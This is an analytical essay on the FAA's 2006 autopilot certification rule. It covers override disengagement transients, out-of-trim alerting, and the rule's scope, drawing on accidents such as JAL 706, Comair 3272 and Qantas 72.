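Neither grade has a limit in g. The FAA explained that the same load might be significant in a small commuter aircraft but not in a jumbo jet, so each case needs its own assessment. That is reasonable, but the load also varies from one part of an aircraft to another, as it did on Flight 706. A test pilot who judged a transient only by how it felt in the cockpit could underestimate its effect in the rear galley.

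The working group's draft of paragraph (d) prohibited a significant transient and any disengagement that left the pilot needing significant force to hold the flight path. The FAA tightened the first limit to a minor transient but dropped the second. An aircraft that is badly out of trim at disengagement now fails to comply only if the result is more than a minor transient under paragraph (d) or a potential hazard under paragraph (l).

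Paragraph (n) also defines a transient as a disturbance "not consistent with response to flightcrew inputs or environmental conditions". This definition is hard to apply to an override, because the pilot's force is itself a crew input. A manufacturer could argue that an MD-11 pitching up under a 50-pound pull was only responding to the pilot's input. The FAA ruled out that reading in its proposal, which applies paragraph (d) to disengagements caused by an override. It would have been clearer to state this in the rule itself.

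### Normal, rare normal and non-normal conditions

The limit on the disturbance when the autopilot disengages depends on the weather and the state of the aircraft. The FAA gave examples of each class of conditions but no exact boundaries between the classes.

| Class | Examples | Largest transient allowed at disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No relevant failures; light to moderate winds, gusts and turbulence; most icing | Minor |
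| Rare normal | Severe turbulence, large gusts, windshear, asymmetric icing | Significant |
| Non-normal | Failed engine, lost hydraulic system, large fuel imbalance | Significant |

The limit is looser in the last two classes because the autopilot may already be close to its maximum authority. For example, if it has been holding the wings level against a large fuel imbalance, the aircraft will start to roll when the autopilot disengages, however well the manufacturer has designed it.

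"Rare normal" describes how severe a condition is, not how often it occurs. A working group member objected that the group had meant the term to imply probability. The FAA replied that an aircraft operating at northern latitudes in autumn or winter might meet severe icing every day, and that the autopilot had to handle it each time.

The three upsets would probably fall into these classes as follows.

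| Upset | Conditions | Limit under the 2006 rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westerly | Normal: smooth air, no failure | Minor | 2.28 g, a broken ankle |
| Flight 706 | Normal or rare normal, depending on how severe the wind change was | Minor or significant | +2.8 g to −0.5 g, one death |
| Falcon 900B | Non-normal: failed feel unit | Significant | +4.7 g to −3.26 g, seven deaths |

The Flight 706 and Falcon upsets were fatal, so they exceeded even the looser limit for a significant transient, which can include only non-fatal injuries. The broken ankle at Westerly exceeded the limit for a minor transient, but paragraph (e) might have allowed it.

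### How long the test pilot waits

To find out how large a transient becomes, a manufacturer has to assume how soon the pilot corrects it. The FAA proposed assuming that the pilot has both hands off the controls when the autopilot disengages. Recognising the upset normally takes less than a second. In climb, cruise, descent and holding, the pilot would then wait at least three more seconds before starting to recover. On approach the wait would be one second, because the pilot is already monitoring the aircraft closely. A manufacturer could leave out these delays if an alert warns the crew before the autopilot disengages.

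The one- and three-second figures match those the 1968 circular used for autopilot failures. They suit an autopilot that disengages by itself while the crew is doing something else, but they suit override badly because an overriding pilot already has at least one hand on the controls and is applying force. Within three seconds of the disengagement on Flight 706, the load had swung from +2.8 g to −0.5 g and the nose was rising again.

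The hands-off assumption could make an aircraft with the MD-11's problem look safer than it is. The MD-11's stability system tended to hold the pitch attitude when nobody touched the column, and the captain's corrections probably enlarged the oscillations. A hands-off test would include neither the force built up on the column nor the pilot's later corrections. The separate override test in the current circular, in which a pilot applies force progressively faster, is therefore essential for showing compliance with paragraph (d).

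### Transport Canada's objection to an injury standard

Canada's aviation authority, Transport Canada, objected to including non-fatal injuries in the definition of a significant transient. It argued that people could interpret the term very differently and that it needlessly complicated the rule. It wanted the FAA to delete the reference to injury and let certification specialists decide whether a transient was acceptable.

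The FAA kept the wording because it matched the guidance on system failures. The agency argued that a common vocabulary would make decisions more consistent and less dependent on each specialist's judgment.

Flight 706 supports part of Transport Canada's case. Passengers at the front said the motion felt like riding a wave, while people at the back hit the ceiling. If everyone had been wearing a seat belt, the same motion might have caused only minor injuries. Whether a motion meets an injury standard therefore depends on where people are and what they are doing, as well as on how the aircraft moves. But Transport Canada had also complained that the definition relied on individual judgment, and its own alternative would have relied on it even more. A limit on the load at the worst-affected seat would be more objective, although the FAA would have had to set it separately for different sizes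 of aircraft.

The draft defined a minor transient as an "abrupt" change involving extra workload or discomfort, and an individual commenter objected that a milder disturbance would not fit this definition. The FAA replied that it had made no change, but in the final text it dropped "abrupt" and wrote only that a minor transient "may involve" those effects.

### Whether an override is a normal event

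The main dispute was about which limit should apply when a pilot's override disengages the autopilot. One member of the working group argued that an override must be non-normal because pilots learn to disengage the autopilot first. The member also feared that the FAA and manufacturers would start treating override as a normal way to disengage an autopilot.

Dassault, which built the Falcon 900B, also disputed the description of an override as normal. It supported the reasonable protection against overrides that new technology had made feasible. But it stressed that the pilot in command was primarily responsible for operating the system properly, which required knowing the aircraft and following the correct procedures.

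The FAA gave two reasons for not classifying an override as a non-normal condition. The first was that an override is a pilot action, whereas the rule's conditions describe weather and failures. The second, more practical reason was that the change would move overrides to paragraph (e), which allows a significant transient and possibly injuries. The agency did change "normal condition" to "normal event" in its explanation, and added that override was not the usual or preferred way to disengage the autopilot.

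The practical answer is better. At Westerly, in smooth air and with no failures, the classification of the override would have decided whether a design that could break a passenger's ankle was acceptable. But the FAA could have reached that result without calling override normal. If an override is an action rather than a condition, the weather and the state of the aircraft already determine the limit. A sentence in paragraph (d) saying that the paragraph covers disengagement by override would have avoided most of the argument.

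Under the FAA's approach, an override during a failure or in severe turbulence still comes under paragraph (e). A pilot who overrides because of a failure may therefore get a rougher disengagement than one who overrides by reflex in calm air. The rougher disengagement is probably unavoidable when the failure itself causes the disturbance, but not when the pilot's built-up force causes it.

In reply to Dassault, the FAA wrote that pilots "may not always follow this training". Flight 706 is good evidence of this if the court was right about the pull. The court found that MD-11 crews at Japan Airlines widely understood that they should not override the autopilot. The captain had read the company's explanation of how an override could cause a sudden pitch change, and its instruction never to override the autopilot. He still overrode it when the speed kept rising and his other attempts to slow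 the aircraft had failed.

Japan Airlines' handling of the hazard also shows how hard it is to give pilots the knowledge Dassault wanted them to have. In October 1996 McDonnell Douglas sent operators a letter describing an accident, evidently the one at Westerly. Japan Airlines decided that the information was not urgent and planned to put it in a newsletter, but had not done so by the time of its own accident eight months later. The airline also did not train crews in the simulator for an autopilot disengaging under an override, because override was prohibited and it had seen no need to practise it.

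Pilots can also override the autopilot by accident, and training in the correct procedure does not help then. In June 1994, one pilot unexpectedly moved the other's seat on an MD-11, which pushed the control column and disengaged the autopilot. The resulting upset injured people on board, according to a summary of the NTSB's *In-flight upset due to unexpected seat movement, McDonnell Douglas MD-11* (1994).

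### Whether safer overrides would encourage the habit

The working group member's fear is more plausible as a concern about pilots than about the FAA. Few pilots learn to fly from certification rules, and a manufacturer can comply with section 25.1329 and still tell crews never to override the autopilot. But pilots also learn from how an aircraft responds. If pushing on the column always disengages the autopilot smoothly, some may begin to do that instead of pressing the disconnect button.

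Pilots may carry the habit of overriding the autopilot from one aircraft type to another. The captain of Flight 706 had flown the Boeing 747 for more than eight years before he moved to the MD-11. Japan Airlines' training guide for the 747 explained that a pilot could override the autopilot with the control wheel. The commission observed that the MD-11 differed in this respect from older aircraft. It did not find that the captain had acted from habit, and he denied overriding the autopilot. But a pilot with his background had at least learned that an override could be harmless.

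The rule could therefore create some risk for a pilot who moves from a newer aircraft to an older one that reacts violently to an override. No commenter offered evidence of how large that risk was, and the FAA did not estimate it. Allowing rough disengagements on new aircraft would be a poor way to reduce the risk, because it would discourage overrides by endangering passengers. Airlines could address it more directly when they train pilots for the older type, by showing them in the simulator what happens when they override its autopilot.

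## Warning the crew that the aircraft is out of trim

The limits on transients apply when the autopilot disengages, but by then the aircraft may be so far out of trim that a gentle handover is no longer possible. An autopilot can counteract a growing tendency to roll or pitch while the flight looks normal, and the aircraft then moves sharply when the autopilot disengages. The FAA therefore recommends in its guidance circular that the crew be alerted beforehand, a principle it calls "bark before bite".

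### How an autopilot hides a growing problem

Suppose ice on one wing produces a rolling moment to the left, and the autopilot counters it with the ailerons. The wings stay level as long as the ailerons can produce an equal and opposite moment. A pilot flying by hand would feel the growing force needed to hold the wheel. With the autopilot engaged, the only sign may be that the wheel has turned a few degrees.

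The autopilot can apply only a limited correcting moment, called its authority. If the out-of-trim rolling moment exceeds that limit, the aircraft begins to roll under the difference between the two. If the autopilot then disengages, its correction disappears and the aircraft rolls under the whole out-of-trim moment. For example, if the out-of-trim moment is 110% of the autopilot's authority, the unbalanced moment jumps from 10% of that authority to 110%.

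The same can happen in pitch if the automatic trim has failed and the autopilot has to hold the elevator deflected. When the trim is working, the autopilot can mask a loss of speed by raising the nose to hold its path and moving the stabilizer to match. The aircraft is then trimmed for a dangerously low speed, and there is no sustained elevator command to detect.

Autopilots can help the crew considerably in bad conditions, so the FAA doesn't want them to disengage whenever such conditions arise. But it asks designers to consider how the autopilot could mask a condition or delay the crew's response. Because ice can build up without the crew noticing, the FAA also advises an alert when icing begins to affect the autopilot's performance.

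### The three situations in the guidance

The circular recommends alerts for conditions that could require exceptional skill or alertness from the pilot after the autopilot disengages. It describes three situations to consider.

A sustained roll command may mean that the autopilot is compensating for uneven ice, fuel or thrust. In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP lost thrust on one engine. The captain lost control and did not stabilise the aircraft until it had descended to 9,500 feet. The NTSB blamed his preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor his instruments, and cited over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

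The second situation is a sustained pitch command, and the FAA's example is a failure of the automatic trim. The British Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Boeing 737-377, G-CELA, 7 July 2006* describes a similar case during a climb over England. A tripped circuit breaker had disabled the autopilot's stabilizer trim, and the aircraft failed to level off at the selected altitude. The commander disconnected the autopilot, had difficulty controlling the pitch accurately and declared an emergency, but landed safely. Investigators found no malfunction to explain the difficulty, so the case doesn't prove that the lost trim caused it.

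The third situation is a bank or pitch angle beyond the autopilot's normal limits. Most autopilots do not command angles beyond set limits, so a larger angle suggests that the pilot needs to intervene. An alert for this situation can catch problems that don't produce a large sustained command.

The alert should normally be a caution or a warning. The FAA lets the manufacturer choose the number and type of alerts, depending on the situation and what the crew has to do about it.

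It also advises setting thresholds that crews will not consider a nuisance, but gives no figures for how large a command should be or how long it should last. Both choices affect how early the alert comes. Suppose the correction grows steadily from zero to the autopilot's limit in a time τ, and the alert sounds after the correction has stayed above a fraction f of the limit for a time T. The crew then has this much warning before the autopilot runs out of authority:

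warning time = (1 − f)τ − T

If the alert triggers five seconds after the autopilot reaches half its authority, the crew gets nearly 15 minutes' warning of a fuel imbalance that takes 30 minutes to reach the limit, but only two seconds' warning of a problem that reaches it in 14 seconds. The same settings could therefore work well for fuel imbalances and be almost useless for a sudden loss of lift on an icy wing. A lower threshold or a shorter delay would give the crew more time, but would also produce more alerts in ordinary turbulence.

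The FAA does not require an out-of-trim alert for functions that put the aircraft out of trim on purpose. Some autopilots trim nose-up during an approach so that the aircraft tends to flare, or raise its nose, for landing. Others hold the rudder deflected to align the aircraft with the runway or to compensate for a failed engine. Some speed-trim systems also move the stabilizer deliberately. Pilots would soon learn to ignore an alert that came on during every normal landing, so the crew should learn about these functions from mode and status indications instead.

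### Guidance, not a binding requirement

Section 25.1329 does not specifically require any of this. The binding paragraphs require a warning after the autopilot disengages, but not an earlier warning that the aircraft is out of trim. The thirteen paragraphs proposed in EASA's *Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) do not require that earlier warning either.

An authority could still press for an alert under other parts of the rule. Paragraph (i) requires indications and alerts that minimise crew errors and confusion about the system's behaviour. Paragraph (e) still limits the disturbance at disengagement in severe weather or after a failure. If an aircraft could meet that limit only when the pilot was ready to take over, the manufacturer would need a way to prepare the pilot. But the requirement would be to limit the disturbance, and a manufacturer could meet it without an alert.

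### Why the autopilot should stay engaged

The FAA prefers the autopilot to disengage when a pilot pushes against it, but to stay engaged when it is holding an out-of-trim aircraft steady. In an override, the pilot and autopilot are working against each other. An autopilot countering a fuel imbalance is doing what the pilot would otherwise have to do by hand, so disengaging it removes the correction before the pilot has taken over.

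Some designs disengage the autopilot automatically when the aircraft is too far out of trim. Where the resulting disturbance could be significant or worse and might catch the pilot unprepared, the FAA advises an alert early enough for the crew to recognise the problem and disengage the autopilot themselves. The pilot can then choose when to disengage and have both hands ready.

This preference assumes that the autopilot is working. If the autopilot itself is causing the roll, keeping it engaged makes the situation worse.

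### The Boeing 747 rolls behind A-92-035

On 12 December 1991, an Evergreen International Boeing 747-100 was flying from New York to Anchorage with cargo and a crew of five. It was cruising at 31,000 feet at night, with the autopilot engaged, when failure lights for the inertial navigation system came on. The crew checked their instruments and found that the aircraft had banked more than 90 degrees to the right without their noticing the roll begin. The NTSB described the event in the letter that contained Recommendation A-92-035.

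The bank reached about 95 degrees. The aircraft lost about 10,000 feet, accelerated from 310 to 420 knots indicated airspeed and reached 98% of the speed of sound. The autopilot was still engaged, and the crew disengaged it to begin the recovery. They then levelled the wings and pulled up at about 3 g. Part of the right wing's lower skin had torn away and damaged the stabilizer, but nobody was hurt.

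The most likely cause was the autopilot's roll computer. Its manufacturer had received the unit for repair three times, twice because of uncommanded roll inputs. The Canadian investigator leading the inquiry also learned of two similar events, both on 747s with faulty roll computers. A British Airways aircraft had slowly rolled to about 52 degrees in April 1989, and an Air Canada aircraft to about 71 degrees in September 1990. In May 1992 a Boeing spokesman nevertheless said the company believed the autopilot was safe and would not warn operators until the Canadian investigation had reached formal findings, according to The Seattle Times' *Autopilots Blamed In Sudden 747 Rolls* (1992).

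The NTSB was concerned that such a roll could be too slow for pilots to feel. The FAA's malfunction tests assumed that a pilot would respond three seconds after recognising a fault, so they did not account for faults that gave the pilot no cue. In A-92-035, the NTSB asked for guidance on these slow failures. In a companion recommendation, A-92-32, it asked for a device on every 747 that would give an aural and visual warning of excessive bank.

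An alert for a sustained roll command would have been unreliable here, because the autopilot was not countering an outside disturbance. A bank alert would very probably have sounded in time. At an illustrative roll rate of 2 degrees a second, the aircraft would have taken more than half a minute to go from 30 degrees of bank to 95. The alert would have needed bank information from a source independent of the faulty computer, or the same failure could have disabled it.

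### Comair Flight 3272

On 9 January 1997, Comair Flight 3272, an Embraer EMB-120 turboprop, crashed near Monroe, Michigan, while approaching Detroit, killing all 29 people on board. Unlike the 747's autopilot, the EMB-120's appeared to be working normally. The NTSB concluded that a thin, rough layer of ice had probably built up on the wings as the aircraft descended from 7,000 to 4,000 feet. The ice that formed in wind-tunnel tests under similar conditions was no more than a quarter of an inch thick and often hard to see.

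The ice began to affect the aircraft's performance about four and a half to five minutes before the autopilot disengaged. The crew could not easily feel this, because the autopilot was flying a series of descents, turns and speed changes. The aircraft was slowing towards the 150 knots assigned by air traffic control when the crew selected a left turn.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:54:10 | The left bank passes 20°; the autopilot turns the wheel right to counter the roll |
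| About 15:54:16 | The bank passes 30° |
| 15:54:21 | The captain points out the low airspeed, now 147 knots |
| 15:54:24 | The bank passes the autopilot's 45° limit; the autopilot disengages |
| 15:54:25 | The stall warning activates |

The ailerons then moved rapidly in the direction of the roll, and the aircraft rolled almost upside down. The pilots responded within a second but never regained control. They had increased power unevenly, to 108% torque on the left engine and 138% on the right, which added to the left roll. The NTSB could not determine why the power was uneven.

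The autopilot normally commanded no more than about 25 degrees of bank (±2.5). An alert at that limit would have sounded at least eight seconds before the autopilot disengaged. Simulator tests after the accident indicated that the pilots could have prevented the loss of control by reducing the angle of attack until almost the moment of disengagement. Eight seconds was probably enough for an attentive crew, although the NTSB said only that the crew "might" have avoided the upset.

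The other alerts in the guidance look less promising. The control wheel had not moved more than 10 degrees until about eight seconds before the upset, so an alert for a sustained roll command would have needed a low threshold and a short delay. The stall warning did not help because its designers had set it to come at an angle of attack of 10 degrees, based on a clean wing that stalled at 18 degrees. A wing section of this type with rough ice could stall at 5 or 6 degrees.

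The crew would also have needed to respond correctly to a bank alert. The immediate danger was that the wing was close to stalling, and disengaging the autopilot alone would have removed the correction it was applying. Another EMB-120 crew, on Westair Flight 7233, disengaged the autopilot when they felt the aircraft shudder in icing. The aircraft rolled from side to side several times and dropped 600 feet below its assigned altitude, but they recovered. The NTSB thought it mattered that their hands were already on the controls.

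This accident led to Recommendation A-98-098, in which the NTSB also cited the Evergreen 747. The NTSB asked the FAA to require an aural warning on all new and existing transport aircraft with autopilots when bank or pitch exceeded the autopilot's command limits. AlliedSignal, an equipment manufacturer, had told investigators that its recent ground proximity warning systems could provide the bank warning. The FAA's response in the circular is broader because it also covers sustained commands, but it is much weaker because it only advises manufacturers to consider an alert and applies only to designs seeking approval under the new rule.

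The NTSB wanted a more drastic remedy for turboprops, with airlines requiring pilots to disengage the autopilot and fly by hand whenever they activated the anti-ice systems. It believed the Comair pilots would then have felt the increasing force on the wheel. They had switched on the propeller de-icing and windshield heat, so such a rule might well have applied to them. But hand-flying increases the workload in conditions where the FAA thinks an autopilot can be useful, and an alert also works when the crew has not recognised the ice at all.

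### Speed loss on approach

On the night of 23 September 2007, a Boeing 737-300 was approaching Bournemouth, England, when its autothrottle (Boeing's term for autothrust) disengaged with the thrust levers at idle. The crew didn't notice. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot gradually raised the nose to hold the glide path and trimmed the stabilizer nose-up, according to the AAIB's *Report on the serious incident to Boeing 737-3Q8, registration G-THOF* (2009).

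The crew had selected 135 knots. The commander noticed that the speed was 125, took control and began a go-around, but the recorded speed was 110 when the thrust levers began to move forward. The stall warning activated within a second and a half. At full thrust, the nose rose to 44 degrees although both pilots were holding the column fully forward. The aircraft stalled and slowed to 82 knots before the pilots recovered and landed safely.

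The pitching-moment balance from the discussion of automatic trim explains why the column was not enough. Suppose the autopilot has trimmed the aircraft at a high angle of attack α₂ with the elevator neutral. The pilot wants to return to a lower angle α₁ while adding thrust that increases the nose-up moment by Δm. Without retrimming, the elevator needed is:

δ = [Δm + A(α₂ − α₁)] / E

The elevator therefore has to counter both the new thrust and the nose-up trim. The thrust is harder to counter at low speed, because the elevator's force falls with the square of the speed while the engines' moment does not. A given increase in thrust needs about 1.5 times as much elevator at 110 knots as at 135 knots, and about 2.7 times as much at 82 knots.

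Two similar events in 2007, one of them on the same aircraft a month later, show how much the crew's response mattered.

| Event | Speed when the crew added thrust, or minimum speed | Engine fan speed | Highest pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfast, June | 112 knots | 96% | 22° |
| Bournemouth, September | 110 knots | 96% to 98% | 44° |
| Same aircraft, October | 128 knots | About 75% | No more than 8° |

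In October the crew responded at a higher airspeed, used less thrust and trimmed forward twice. The three crews faced different airspeeds and pitch angles, so the table doesn't separate the effects of these actions, but each action reduces the elevator needed.

An out-of-trim alert would probably not have sounded at Bournemouth. The trim was working, so the autopilot did not have to hold a sustained elevator command. The nose had risen to only about 12 degrees, probably within an autopilot's normal limits, when the stall warning activated. A low-speed alert would have been more useful. The aircraft was slowing at about 1.5 knots a second, so an alert at the reference landing speed of 129 knots would have come about 13 seconds before the levers moved.

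A more serious case occurred seventeen months later, on 25 February 2009, when a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam, killing nine people and injuring 120. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the left radio altimeter had shown a height of −8 feet, which led the autothrottle to reduce thrust as if the aircraft were about to land. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the autopilot meanwhile raised the nose to stay on the glide path. The board also cited how controllers had positioned the aircraft for the approach and the crew's failure to go around despite signs that they should.

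A timeline in AeroSafety World (2010) shows the speed falling below 144 knots at 750 feet. The stall warning activated 24 seconds later, at 460 feet. Even a low-speed alert halfway through that interval would have warned the crew 12 seconds earlier and about 145 feet higher. As at Bournemouth, an alert for a sustained pitch command might never have sounded.

These events fall under a different part of the rule, paragraph (h), which is binding. It requires a means of keeping the speed within an acceptable margin of the normal range while the flight guidance system is in use. The FAA adopted it because it considered relying on pilots to watch the airspeed inadequate, and because ordinary stall warnings can come too late. A manufacturer may comply by having the system correct the speed, or by having it alert the crew and then either disengage or stay in its current mode. A manufacturer that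 relies on the alert alone must show that the alert comes early enough. Low-speed alerts should include both a sound and a visual signal.

The circular treats approach mode as a possible exception to its general advice on low-speed protection, although both 737s were on an approach. Paragraph (h) has no such exception, so a manufacturer still needs an acceptable way to protect the speed in approach mode.

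The AAIB looked at a different requirement, the new European rule that the crew must get a caution when autothrust disengages. It found that the 737-300's flashing light would meet this rule even on a new design, and asked EASA to review whether the rule ensured suitable alerts. A stronger disengagement alert might have helped at Bournemouth, but not at Amsterdam, where the thrust fell because the autothrottle had entered its landing mode. An alert based on speed would have covered both cases.

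An alert could also be based on stabilizer movement, as the NTSB requested for the A300 after Nagoya. Such an alert could have drawn the crew's attention to the trim at Bournemouth, but it could also go off on normal approaches, when the stabilizer moves as the aircraft slows and extends its flaps. An alert for continued nose-up trim below the selected speed would be more selective.

### Removing the reaction delay from tests

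Manufacturers have a practical incentive to fit an alert before disengagement, because it lets them leave the three-second wait out of the cruise tests.

The delay can greatly affect the result. If the aircraft rolls with a constant acceleration a, its bank changes by ½at² in t seconds. At an illustrative 5 degrees per second squared, it rolls 2.5 degrees in the one second a pilot may need to recognise the upset, but 40 degrees by the end of the delay, at four seconds. Aerodynamic damping would reduce the difference in a real aircraft, but a design could still fail with the delay and pass without it, even though it behaves the same way after disengagement in both cases.

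The allowance is reasonable only if the alert reliably gets the pilot's attention, and the autothrottle light at Bournemouth did not. It flashed red for a disconnect, but it also routinely flashed amber for long periods during approaches, and the AAIB thought crews were probably filtering it out. In a limited study of 737 flight data, the AAIB found that on 0.3% of flights the disconnect warning lasted more than nine seconds with no recorded manual disconnection. A manufacturer claiming the shorter reaction time should therefore have to test the alert on crews who are busy with an approach and don't know it is coming.

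The Comair pilots moved the controls within a second of the autopilot disengaging, well inside the three-second assumption, but still crashed. When a wing is close to stalling, the alert has to come early enough for the crew to lower the nose and gain speed before the autopilot disengages.

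## Aircraft and automatic functions that the rule leaves out

Section 25.1329 applies to only some of the aircraft in service and only some of their automatic functions. Manufacturers can keep building designs approved before 2006 without meeting it, unless they change the design substantially. The rule also covers only the flight guidance system, not the flight control system, which turns the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces and, on many airliners, adds commands of its own. On Qantas Flight 72 and in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the autopilot was off when an automatic function pushed the nose down against the pilot.

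### When a modified aircraft has to comply

Manufacturers often develop new models by amending an old type certificate, and other companies modify aircraft under supplemental type certificates. The changed product rule, section 21.101, determines which version of the certification rules applies to the modified aircraft. According to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, the agency needed the rule because successive small changes had added up to significant differences from the original product. As published (FAA, 2000), the rule began to apply to major changes after 18 months for transport aircraft and 30 months for other aircraft.

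By default, the changed aircraft must meet the requirements in force on the application date. NATA's *Changed Aeronautical Products Advisory Circular* (2009), a trade association's summary, lists four exceptions. An applicant may use older requirements if the change is not significant, if it does not affect the area in question, if compliance would be impractical, or if compliance would add little to safety.

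A change is significant if it invalidates the original design and certification assumptions "at the product level", meaning for the aircraft as a whole. The FAA explained how this applied to autopilots in its 2004 proposal.

| Change | FAA's classification | Version of section 25.1329 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding automatic landing for the first time | Significant | Current, unless another exception applies |
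| Replacing an analog autopilot with a digital one | Not significant | An earlier version is allowed |
| Replacing the autopilot as part of a completely new flight deck | Possibly significant as a whole | Current, if the whole change is significant |

A company that replaces only the autopilot may choose an earlier version of the rule, but not one older than the aircraft's original certification. The earlier version is allowed only if the FAA considers it adequate, so the FAA could in principle insist on the override provisions.

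The FAA's examples depend on whether the aircraft gains a new function, which is a poor guide to whether an override is dangerous. The hazard at Nagoya came from how the autopilot and automatic trim responded to a push on the column. A digital autopilot could respond the same way as the analog one it replaced. The company choosing the new autopilot is also well placed to add a force disconnect, because it is already redesigning and testing the system.

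The FAA's main argument for leniency is that a strict rule could discourage owners from modernizing. It gave the example of speed protection, which needs angle-of-attack sensors that smaller aircraft may lack. If the FAA required owners to install those sensors, some might keep their old autopilots and miss the other safety improvements. This is a good reason to excuse an applicant from the speed protection paragraph, but it is less convincing for override, because the FAA expected manufacturers to need only a force sensor on the column.

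The FAA can excuse even an applicant making a significant change if compliance would be impractical. One way to show this is to demonstrate that compliance would take resources out of proportion to the safety benefit. The FAA judges each requirement separately, so an aircraft might have to meet the paragraph on override but not the one on speed protection. The FAA's *AC 21.101-1B* (2016), the later guidance on changed products, includes an appendix on using an aircraft's service experience to justify an exception. However, service experience is weak evidence about override, because an aircraft that is dangerous when a crew pushes against the autopilot can fly for years without an accident if crews rarely do so.

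The FAA left modified aircraft out of its cost estimate for the 2006 rule. It reasoned that requirements would not apply where they were impractical, so modified aircraft would comply only where doing so was worth the cost. The FAA did not indicate how many older aircraft the rule would reach.

### Voluntary compliance by large airliners

The age limit matters less if older designs were already safe to override. In 2004 the FAA stated that large transport aircraft then in production already met the proposed requirements. The FAA was more cautious in its final rule, stating that these aircraft "already voluntarily meet the key provisions", and elsewhere that they either complied or could do so at minor cost.

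The FAA's claim about aircraft in production in 2004 is plausible for override, since the NTSB had found in 1994 that Boeing and Douglas autopilots disengaged in several ways when a pilot opposed them. The autopilot on one Douglas design, the MD-11, disengaged so abruptly that people were hurt, but the claim did not cover that aircraft because Boeing, McDonnell Douglas's successor, had delivered the last one in 2001. The preamble does not specify which provisions the FAA considered "key" or how it had checked them.

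A design that meets a provision voluntarily may behave as well as one that is required to, but nobody has had to demonstrate that it does. The manufacturer of an older autopilot may never have examined what happens when the pilot releases the controls after overriding it.

### The boundary between flight guidance and flight control

One commenter on the 2006 rule worried that parts of a disengaged autopilot could stay connected to the controls and jam them. The FAA replied that anything still attached when the flight guidance system is not in use belongs to the primary flight controls or the propulsion system, and that other sections cover it.

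One of those sections, 25.672, comes close to an override rule. It covers systems that augment an aircraft's stability, and requires that a pilot be able to counter a failure initially without exceptional skill or strength. The designer can meet this requirement by letting the pilot either deactivate the system or overcome the failure with normal movements of the controls, so a switch can be enough, as it was under the old rule for light aircraft. Section 25.672 does not prohibit the system from working against a pilot who has not yet switched it off.

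The FAA's rule applies only to functions that count as flight guidance. An autopilot that trims against the pilot must not create a potential hazard, but a flight control function that moves the same stabilizer in the same way comes under different requirements. Yet when the FAA rejected a simple merger of the old American and European autopilot rules, it argued that standards should address functions "regardless of which systems host the functionality".

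### Limits that pilots cannot exceed

Airbus introduced digital fly-by-wire controls to airliners with the A320 in 1988. The pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In their normal mode, the computers also provide envelope protection. They keep the load between −1 and +2.5 g with the flaps retracted, limit bank to 67 degrees and hold the angle of attack below the stall. If the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the aircraft flies at the highest angle of attack the computers allow, and pulling harder does not increase it.

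Part 25 did not anticipate such designs, so the FAA approved them under special conditions, which are extra requirements for a novel feature on a particular aircraft. One set appeared on 11 April 2006 in the same issue of the Federal Register as the override rule. It required that a pilot be able to hold the stick fully back without encountering dangerous behaviour, and always be able to reduce the angle of attack by normal use of the control. It also required that protection at high angles of attack not interfere with recovery from windshear. These conditions protect a pilot who wants to lower the nose, but they help less when the protection lowers the nose by mistake.

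Boeing took a different approach with the fly-by-wire 777, which entered service in 1995. Its computers make it harder for the pilot to exceed the limits but do not prevent it. If the bank exceeds about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back towards a shallower bank, but the pilot can overcome this with more force. Near the stall, the column becomes heavier, and the pilot cannot trim away the extra force. The crew can also switch off the primary flight computers, which gives the pilot more direct control of the surfaces.

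The argument for firm limits is strongest when a pilot has to react immediately. A crew that sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back without judging how close the wing is to stalling. When US Airways Flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines in January 2009, the A320's software protected against a stall as the captain flew slowly towards the Hudson River. But the ditching also gives some support to the other side, because the same software weakened his last nose-up commands before the aircraft hit the water.

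The crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407, a Bombardier turboprop, near Buffalo in February 2009 shows the danger of letting pilots overpower an automatic limit. As the aircraft approached a stall, its stick pusher moved the control column forward to lower the nose and prevent the stall. The captain pulled back against it each time it activated. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 50 people.

Supporters of limits that pilots can exceed often cite the China Airlines Boeing 747SP that fell out of control in 1985. The crew recovered at about 5 g, roughly twice the load an Airbus would have allowed, and landed the damaged aircraft safely. It isn't clear that the captain needed to pull so hard, and a bank limit might have prevented the fall. Still, the case shows that an airframe can survive loads beyond its certified limit, and that a pilot could reasonably accept damage to the aircraft to avoid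 hitting the sea.

The choice depends on how often each kind of mistake leads to disaster. For a given limit, let p be the rate of accidents in which pilots exceed it by mistake, b the rate at which pilots have to exceed it to survive, and f the rate at which false data make a firm limit cause an accident. If all these accidents are equally severe, the firm limit is safer when:

p > b + f

The accident record does not directly measure p on an aircraft with firm limits, because it does not include the accidents that those limits prevent. Manufacturers are also difficult to compare, because their aircraft differ in much more than their limits. The comparison does show that a design is vulnerable to pilots' misjudgment if they can overpower its limits, and to computer errors about the aircraft's actual state if they cannot.

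### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia with 315 people on board. One of its three air data and inertial reference units began sending intermittent false data, including brief spikes in angle of attack. The autopilot disengaged. About two minutes after the fault began, while the captain was flying by hand, the aircraft suddenly pitched nose-down.

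In its 2011 final report, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the upset to how the flight control computers filtered out false values. The computers normally averaged two angle-of-attack readings and compared the readings with one another. When one differed too much from the rest, they ignored the new data and kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike, but if a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could accept it as real.

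The computers then reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall. Two functions together commanded 10 degrees of nose-down elevator. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but this seemed to have no effect at first. The aircraft descended 650 feet before he recovered, and a smaller upset followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed safely.

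A limit that the captain could override by force would have given the captain some control sooner, but it probably wouldn't have prevented most of the injuries. The first pitch-down threw people against the ceiling almost immediately, before a pilot could be expected to counter it. Preventing the false command therefore mattered more than making it easier to override, and Airbus redesigned the filtering.

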